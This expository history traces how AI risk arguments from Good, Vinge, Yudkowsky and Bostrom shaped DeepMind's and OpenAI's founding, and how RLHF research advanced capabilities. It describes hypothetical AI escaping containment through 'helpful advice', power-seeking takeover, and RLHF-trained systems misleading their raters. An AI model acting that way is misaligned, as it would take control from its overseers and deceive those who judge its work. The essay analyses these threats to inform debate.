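# How AI developers and accelerationists took up arguments about AI risk and left out the caution

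## What does the argument about AI risk say, and which parts can be dropped?

The argument about AI risk is that engineers could build machines more intelligent than people, that these machines could do enormous harm, and that people should therefore build them slowly or wait until they know how to make them safe. Many people accepted the first claim but not the conclusion, including founders of leading AI companies, investors, government officials and the effective accelerationists, an online movement begun in 2022 whose members want AI to advance as fast as possible. Critics accuse these groups of taking from the argument an excitement about powerful AI and ignoring the warning. Some members of these groups reply that they accept the warning but draw a different conclusion from it, and others reply that the warning was wrong.

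The argument about AI risk is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage "take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas; Muehlhauser, 2012). The argument's modern form owes a great deal to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and formerly called the Singularity Institute. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) dates MIRI's work on the subject to 2001. Much of the writing appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started, where newcomers could begin with a layman's guide such as the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Money and recruits came in large part from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their donations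 and careers. The safety community is, loosely, the researchers, writers and funders, from these circles and others, who treat advanced AI as a possible catastrophe.

Its members write about two levels of machine ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost everything that matters.

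### Power, danger, restraint

The argument contains three claims, each with its own steps. The power claim is that advanced AI is feasible, perhaps soon, and would transform the world. The danger claim is that such AI could escape its builders' control and harm everyone, including the builders. The restraint claim is the practical conclusion that people should slow the work down, coordinate it or stop it until it is safe.

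The philosopher David Chalmers wrote out the power claim with unusual care. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
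3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. One of his arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would count as AI. The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at intellectual work would design a better machine, which would design a still better one, and so on. Good called this loop the intelligence explosion, and a newer name is recursive self-improvement. The Singularity, in the sense most relevant here, is the point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for humans to foresee or steer.

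Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, or people deciding that a singularity would be bad and banning the research. With this qualification, the power claim still allows people to choose not to build such systems.

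How fast the loop would run is a separate question, which Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, *k* was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, *k* stands for the return on intelligence spent on producing more intelligence. If *k* is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress peters out. If it is slightly above 1, economic growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If it is far above 1, a single system could get ahead of everyone else. Small differences matter a great deal. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, and it was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons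 arrived late. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says outright that the pile is an illustration and that he is not arguing by analogy.

The danger claim has messier steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which in outline is this:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand their own situation.
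2. Builders will find it harder to make such systems free of unintended power-seeking than to make systems that have it.
3. Some of the systems will take power from people, and if humanity loses it for good, that is an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual support for it. As AI systems grow more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision, and those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because more resources help with almost any goal. Researchers support this with examples of systems that learned to pursue something other than what their designers wanted. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making a system's aims and behaviour match what people want.

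AI that seizes power is only one route to disaster. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts every imaginable way AI could lead to the killing of all humans according to who intended it: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. It describes these futures so that people can deliberately avoid them.

The case for restraint needs further premises, which writers often leave unstated. It assumes that more time would make AI safer, that somebody less careful wouldn't simply take over the work of those who slow down, that a slowdown is achievable, and that it would do more good than harm. The last is hard to judge when the technology might also cure diseases.

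Nobody can believe the danger claim without some version of the power claim, since Carlsmith's first step more or less is the power claim. Anyone who wants to give the warning therefore has to teach the power claim first. But a reader can accept the power claim without accepting the danger claim. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, says in a footnote that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and that even a very fast takeoff is not necessarily either. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race as possible results of the same event. So a reader who accepts the power claim and stops there has made no mistake in logic, but has not settled whether that power would be dangerous.

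### Good's last invention

Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, published his argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. In his most famous sentence, he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough" to explain to people how they could control it. Barrat prints the whole sentence in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and remarks that writers often omit its second half.

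*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that brought the Singularity to a wide public, quotes I. J. Good's passage at the head of a section but leaves out the proviso. The quotation stops at "ever make", with a full stop and no ellipsis. The cut may reflect Kurzweil's optimism, since he expects the Singularity to free people from the limits of their bodies and brains. Ben Goertzel, an admirer of Good who works on building AGI, also left out the proviso when he restated the idea in an interview with Big Think. He called the prospect of an intelligence explosion in his lifetime "rather exciting", though he allowed that the result might be war.

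But Chalmers ends the quotation at the same word, as does Yudkowsky in a paper for MIRI, and neither wanted to hide the danger. Good himself used the phrase again in the same paper without the proviso. Vinge (1993) quotes both passages in *Technological Singularity*, including the proviso, and thinks Good was too mild, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A shortened quotation is therefore weak evidence about the person who shortened it, though it does show how the idea could reach readers without its condition.

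The proviso is part of the danger claim, and Good was not asking anyone to slow down. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already said that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's longtime assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening line should read "extinction". He now fully accepted the danger claim but still saw no use in restraint, because he thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

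### What optimists and pessimists share

*Making AI Inevitable*, a paper by two political scientists (Fisher and Severini, 2025), argues that people who hope for AGI and people who fear it both expect AI to transform society. It treats whether AI will do so as a separate question, which comes before whether the change will help or harm, and calls everyone who answers yes a "transformationalist". Transformationalists include Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, as well as Kurzweil and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "Skeptics", such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that AI will live up to these expectations or that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

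The study also divides the transformationalists into weak and strong, a distinction that matters directly for restraint. Weak transformationalists, including Bostrom, think superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and it proves technically feasible. Strong transformationalists think it is inevitable, as Vinge did. He gave three reasons: accelerating progress, the intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage, which would drive people to do anything to be first. In 2021, Altman described a future that is both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

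If AI is only likely, people can still decide against it, as Chalmers's defeaters allow, but if it is unstoppable, asking anyone to hold back is pointless and the only choice left is who gets there first. Someone can therefore drop the restraint claim without disputing the danger, by changing "probably" to "certainly". Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They argue for this mechanism, which they take from Vinge, but do not test whether any company sped up because of what its leaders believed.

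They also suspect that the pessimists inherited more from the optimists than they admitted. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys of experts instead, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and only 31 percent of those asked in the later survey replied. People who already took the Singularity seriously were probably over-represented. This helps to explain why readers could move so easily from a book of warnings about AI to a programme for building it.

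### Four ways to keep part of the argument

Selective adoption means taking up the power claim from writers who made all three claims, while leaving out the danger claim, the restraint claim, or both. People have done this in at least four ways.

- Some deny the danger. They agree that AI will change everything and hold that the fears are mistaken. The investor Marc Andreessen began his manifesto of 2023 with the words "We are being lied to", meaning lied to about the harms of technology, as Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, reported.
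- Some accept the danger and conclude that they must build first, because somebody will build it and careless people might get there sooner. Critics put the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI here.
- Some expect AI to replace humans and welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs" and the "children of our minds", in words that Kurzweil quotes. Parts of effective accelerationism have a similar flavour.
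- Some keep a forecast or a technique and drop the purpose behind it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, appears in Harding and Kirk-Giannini among the methods for preventing harm from AI. The same training makes a chatbot more useful to customers, and a company can want it for that reason alone.

People who deny that AI is dangerous can fairly be said to have dropped the caution, but it is disputed whether the same is true of those who try to build it first. A founder who says that AI could kill everyone, and then builds it, has kept the warning and perhaps repeats it more loudly than the people it came from, but has dropped the conclusion that everybody should wait. The founder will answer that having a careful developer in the lead is the best form of caution available. Whether that is right depends on the unstated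 premises of the restraint claim, above all whether slowing down merely passes the work to someone worse.

To show that someone adopted ideas selectively, we need evidence that they encountered the ideas, a record of what they said about accepting them, and conduct that shows what they set aside. Moravec had published his forecast by 1988, well before MIRI or LessWrong existed, so he is an example of the view but did not adopt it from them. Yudkowsky quoted only part of Good's sentence, but his own footnote and his life's work at MIRI show that he set nothing aside. Altman's case is less clear. Fisher and Severini note that he endorsed *Superintelligence*, as did Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the investor Peter Thiel. These endorsements are good evidence that all four had encountered the argument, but poor evidence that they agreed with every chapter, and they don't establish which parts the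 four acted on when they later founded and funded companies.

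## How did writing about superintelligence help to found DeepMind and OpenAI?

DeepMind and OpenAI grew out of a small circle of people who had been discussing superintelligence for years. Their talks, donations and emails show much of how it happened. The circle's earliest writing claimed that superintelligence would be powerful but included very little caution. Its most energetic young author later reversed his position, but by then at least one future founder of DeepMind had heard him speak.

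### The Singularity before the warning

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea of the Singularity its modern form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

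He thought human extinction was possible, and that it might not be the scariest possibility. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. If its keepers thought a million times more slowly than it did, it would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. A legal ban on such machines, he argued, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought people had only some freedom to set the initial conditions, so that events might take a less harmful course.

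A worried reader who accepts Vinge's argument has few useful options, and one of them is to help build AI. Vinge himself recommended a milder course, which was more work on tools that make people cleverer, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. But his reasoning about bans is very close to what the founders of OpenAI told each other 22 years later.

The idea interested the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to overcome death and other human limits. They argued about it on an internet mailing list, where Eliezer Yudkowsky announced his first essay on the subject at 17. In that message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

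Yudkowsky held this view even though he knew of the danger. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he wrote that he had once been sure he would survive and be upgraded. He was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but he now accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms, simply because it was efficient. He said his dedication to the Singularity would be much the same whether the chance of the darker outcomes was 0 or 90 percent, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

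Yudkowsky based this view on an argument about morality that he later described and disowned. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, a superintelligence would probably discover them and act on them. If they don't exist, nothing of value would be lost even if it killed everyone. Either way, people should build it. So in 1998 Yudkowsky, who later became one of the sternest critics of the AI companies, believed in the power of AI and accepted that it might be dangerous, but rejected restraint. Critics now accuse the companies' founders of the same combination, although the founders say they are building AI to prevent extinction, whereas Yudkowsky was then willing to accept it.

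In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies and resources that the project would need and proposed an institution to carry it out. In July 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institution that later became MIRI. According to MIRI's website, its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its early tax forms gave a slightly different purpose, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features that such a mind would need.

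By 2001 Yudkowsky saw safety as an engineering problem, but he still wanted to go ahead. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) dates the change in his thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI earlier without feeling that failure was possible, much as a teenager knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. Now he concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. His readers had seen his claims about AI's power in 1996 and about its danger in stages from 1998, but they saw his case for restraint only after 2002.

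MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until somebody solves alignment, but in the 2000s it still intended that somebody careful, quite possibly its own staff, would build AGI. Its stated mission from 2007 was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI led by Ben Goertzel, who was then MIRI's director of research. People who met these ideas in the 2000s heard, roughly, that AGI was coming and that the right people needed to build it first. They could have gone from that message to founding a company without reading very selectively.

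### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who co-founded DeepMind, heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000. Yudkowsky was still trying to hurry the Singularity along, so the talk can't have included his warning in its later form. But Legg kept following the discussion, and the warning did reach him. At the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

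That September, Legg answered Yudkowsky's account of the reversal in the comments. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because somebody who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that followed Yudkowsky's order was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome.

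Legg left an unusually clear record of understanding the case for restraint and rejecting it. He did not dispute the danger, but he doubted one of the case's unstated premises, that nobody less careful would overtake those who waited. Two years later he was starting an AGI company.

The money came through Yudkowsky's institute. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations to it over the winter of 2005–06 and then joined its board of advisors. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and it ran the conference every year until 2012. The programme covered AI along with brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. It was an odd conference for a charity worried about AI to run, and when the institute sold it to Singularity University, one supporter, Joshua Fox, remarked that it had always been "off-topic". But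 few places were better for someone who wanted to raise money for AGI.

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had become a neuroscientist, spoke at the Summit in August 2010. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling in mid-sentence before saying that he wanted to build AGI, an ambition few respectable scientists admitted to at the time. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London, and both had come to the Summit hoping to reach Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis has said that he talked to Thiel about chess instead of business, which led to an invitation to return and pitch. Thiel and his venture firm invested $2.25 million in DeepMind.

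Two of DeepMind's other early investors were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also donated to the Singularity Institute. Over the same winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to it. Elon Musk came to the subject later. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a conversation in which Musk said that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a hostile AI could follow people there. Musk invested, and in 2014 he told CNBC that he had done so to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not to make a return.

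Legg kept talking about extinction even after he had a company to protect. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human-level AI was to lead quickly to extinction, he said that it might be 5 percent or 50 percent and that nobody had a good estimate. Founders who only wanted the excitement probably wouldn't have given such numbers. The founders still held that AI was dangerous, but instead of waiting to build it, they relied on their own care and on control over what happened to the technology.

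DeepMind's founders struggled to keep control of their work after Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They obtained a ban on its military use and the promise of an ethics board. They also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was to give a special panel authority over AGI if DeepMind ever built it. The ethics board met in 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Google never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had turned them down.

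The military condition no longer holds either. Google dropped its public pledge against AI for weapons in February 2025. It later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who says he had tried to stop the agreement, resigned. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

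It is unclear whether the founders dropped the safeguards or lost them. They seem to have bargained in earnest and for a long time, but they had already sold the company, and the research continued while they bargained. In an interview published by Stanford's business school in June 2026, Hassabis said the broad arcs of the 2010 plan had gone "unbelievably well" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

Thiel drifted away from the people who had introduced him to DeepMind. His foundation stopped supporting Yudkowsky's institute in 2015, and he came to think that the institute's circle had turned against technology altogether. In a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the sort of people who could be the Antichrist. He meant this more literally than it may sound. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety and deliver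 a stagnant world government, and AI is the only technology with much promise of preventing stagnation.

Thiel is an imperfect example of selective adoption, because he discarded more than the caution. In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI would probably matter about as much as the internet had, which is far less than an intelligence explosion would matter. He seems to have supported the argument as a case for acceleration, then lost patience when people used it to call for restraint.

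### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders took up the warning more directly, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in the summer of 2014. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

By then Musk had fallen out with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind and, according to Isaacson, had told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. At one of Musk's birthday parties the two men argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced humans. Page thought that it might just be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species for no good reason. Isaacson dates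 the argument to 2013 and other accounts to 2015, and the story comes mostly from Musk and his guests. If it is accurate, Page's view was much like the one Yudkowsky had held at 18.

Sam Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. In February 2014 he wrote on his blog that people were neglecting AI, but warned that it probably wouldn't work. A year later, after Bostrom's book had come out, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post, in March 2015, he asked governments to regulate the development of such intelligence, monitor the groups working on it and require safeguards.

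On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, organised so that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and promised that the group would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

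This email, which became public through a later lawsuit, is the best single piece of evidence about how OpenAI's founders used the argument. Altman did not deny the danger and still favoured some restraint by governments, but he had given up hope that anyone would stop. His "almost definitely not" came close to treating AI as unstoppable, and the rest of his argument followed Vinge's reasoning about bans. In June he sent Musk a fuller plan to create the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and make safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

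OpenAI opened in December 2015. According to Fortune (2023), it was to be a nonprofit "explicitly dedicated to democratizing the benefits" of advanced AI. Its founders wanted to keep one company from controlling AI by sharing it widely. Yudkowsky was appalled by the launch. He wrote in 2021 that nothing else Musk did could make up for how badly it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought the few people working on AGI had shared a spirit of cooperation, and that the launch had turned the subject into a quarrel about who should own AGI.

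Early in 2016 the founders discussed an essay that raised a version of this objection. It argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps the least scrupulous builder. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, agreed and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, since "open" meant only that everyone should share the benefits. Musk answered "Yup". This time the founders took the danger claim seriously enough to change a founding principle, but they used it to justify secrecy and did not slow the work.

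### What OpenAI gave up later

The emails record intentions from OpenAI's early days, when promises were easy to make. OpenAI's actions once it had rivals, products and investors are a better test of how much caution remained.

A 2017 proposal called for AI labs to form a coalition instead of racing. The closest OpenAI came to publicly committing to that idea was in its Charter of April 2018. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. This is a real commitment to restraint, but OpenAI itself decides which projects share its values and what counts as close, and it has never announced that the clause applied to anyone.

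In an email of October 2022, Altman discussed releasing a model as a way to deter rivals. Taken alone, this could be a kind of caution, because fewer competitors might mean less of a race. But any business would like fewer competitors, and the email doesn't make clear which motive weighed more. It does show that OpenAI's leaders were by then thinking of releases as a way to compete.

ChatGPT followed in November. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman said he had "zero regrets" about the release and considered it a great public service. He argued that if OpenAI had gone on building in private, people would have met a much stronger system with no time to adjust. This safety argument has some merit as a reason to show people what exists, but it doesn't by itself support building the next model quickly.

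In January 2023 Microsoft made a huge new investment in OpenAI. Fortune reported that Altman's team would in effect hand over control of the company until it had earned enough to pay back Microsoft's capital and more. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AGI away from another giant company, but within eight years they depended on Microsoft.

Critics have also pointed to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the company aimed to build AGI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it aimed to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filing for 2021 did not contain the word either, and the new sentence is close to one in the 2018 Charter, which discusses safety at length. The clause about financial return deserves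 more attention, since it had been there from the beginning and disappeared while OpenAI was turning its business into a company with ordinary shareholders.

*Musk v. Altman* was about that conversion. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. The exhibits reflected badly on both sides. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that the structure he wanted would give him absolute control over AGI, although OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk wrote in 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected a modest charity. The $150 billion suit failed in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

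The jury ruled on Musk's legal claims against the company, so the verdict doesn't show whether any founder was still sincerely worried about AI. The emails are more useful to historians because they show that from 2015 to 2018 the founders argued a great deal about who should control AGI and hardly at all about whether to wait.

Founders of DeepMind and OpenAI still talk about the risk of human extinction, whatever else they left out of the argument. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in The New Atlantis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

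### Should careful people get there first?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says simply that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel. This omits Altman's hedge and the fact that he was teasing Yudkowsky, who he knew would hate the compliment.

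Some of the tweet's claims are better supported than others. The introduction to Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind. Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so he is a good witness to that, although his posts and emails from 2015 point to Bostrom and Google. "More than anyone else" is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and Altman was in no better position than other people to know that.

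He added that the safest combination was probably for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. This is part of a wider defence, versions of which the founders of both companies have made, that the best caution available is to have a careful developer in the lead. They reason that if AGI is coming whatever any one group decides, stepping aside would only remove the most careful person from the race.

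Yudkowsky had tried to answer the founders' defence in the same 2008 essay that Legg commented on. He suspected that AGI researchers who warned that others would build it first could vividly imagine someone else getting the headlines, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. More importantly, he denied that being the best available project was good enough. The founders' defence compared builders with one another, but he measured each against the difficulty of the problem, which even the most careful of ten teams could fail to solve.

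Legg predicted that solving safety would take longer than building powerful AI. Eighteen years later, MIRI agrees, and says that its own efforts failed and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. This is also the outcome Yudkowsky feared if the field refused to wait. Legg's forecast was good, but that does not mean acting on it was wise, because every capable person who decided to build AI helped make the forecast come true.

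Another weakness of the defence is that anyone who trusts himself more than the current leader can use it. DeepMind's founders thought they would be more careful than whoever else might build AGI. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI largely because they did not trust Google with DeepMind. By 2016 Musk was complaining of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Some of OpenAI's senior staff later left and founded Anthropic, partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023, months after signing a public letter asking for a pause. The result was four companies where there might have been one, though each group could give reasons for its distrust, some of them good.

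It also matters whether the careful person is really careful, and outsiders have trouble finding out. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by OpenAI staff, among them Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that the New Yorker's reporters summed up as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members took the memos as proof that Altman should not have been in charge of such a technology. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within five days. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. These are allegations from colleagues, several of whom became competitors. Still, the accusers had worked beside Altman for years and had accepted the argument for building AGI first, provided they could trust the builder.

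## How did safety research become a reason to build stronger models?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI argued that careful people should build AGI first, and they hired researchers to work on safety. Some of those researchers later made AI much more capable and profitable. They developed RLHF, which helped turn language models into chatbots that the public wanted to use, and some led the effort to make the models larger. Critics think "safety research" became a respectable name for building stronger AI. The researchers reply that nobody can learn to control powerful systems without studying them, and that somebody would have built them anyway.

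### Training a model on people's judgements

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries things, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. This works well for games, which have clear rules about who wins. But nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or an honest summary, and a system trained on a bad formula will learn to score well by doing the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences instead of a formula, because people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even when they can't say why.

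OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, which it described in a paper of March 2022. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of thousands more prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
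3. The first model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its scores rose.

The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the third step, the model also loses points for drifting too far from the version that imitated people. Without that penalty, it tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

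RLHF rewards a system for output that looks good to human raters, so a system much cleverer than its raters could learn to mislead them. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, knew this from the start. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the technique as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people to judge other AI systems, such as debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. Before 2017, he recalls, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong afterwards. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study how it failed.

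### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the first well-known demonstration in 2017. They included Christiano and his manager at OpenAI at the time, Dario Amodei, as well as DeepMind's Shane Legg. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

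Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, built a team that finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky liked a follow-up on writing summaries, because the researchers had expected the method to break down under too much optimization and had measured how much it could take. Christiano thought the result looked ready for use in products, and some of his team began to apply it to them. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

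The InstructGPT paper shows how much the technique could improve a product. Raters compared models' answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose prompts had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was first given a few examples of how to follow instructions.

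Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, uses this comparison in *What just happened?* (2026), a long history of how alignment researchers advanced AI. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had also had supervised fine-tuning. The paper's famous comparison was with plain GPT-3, and the fine-tuned model was only a common baseline in the chart. The mistake matters because InstructGPT had learned from both imitation and ratings, and GPT-3 from neither, so the comparison can't show how much the ratings added. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluator METR, raised another doubt, that InstructGPT had been trained to please these particular raters. OpenAI had partly dealt with that by also asking raters who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar.

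By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Another OpenAI researcher recalls telling everyone involved that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact". ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", came out in November 2022 and reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT.

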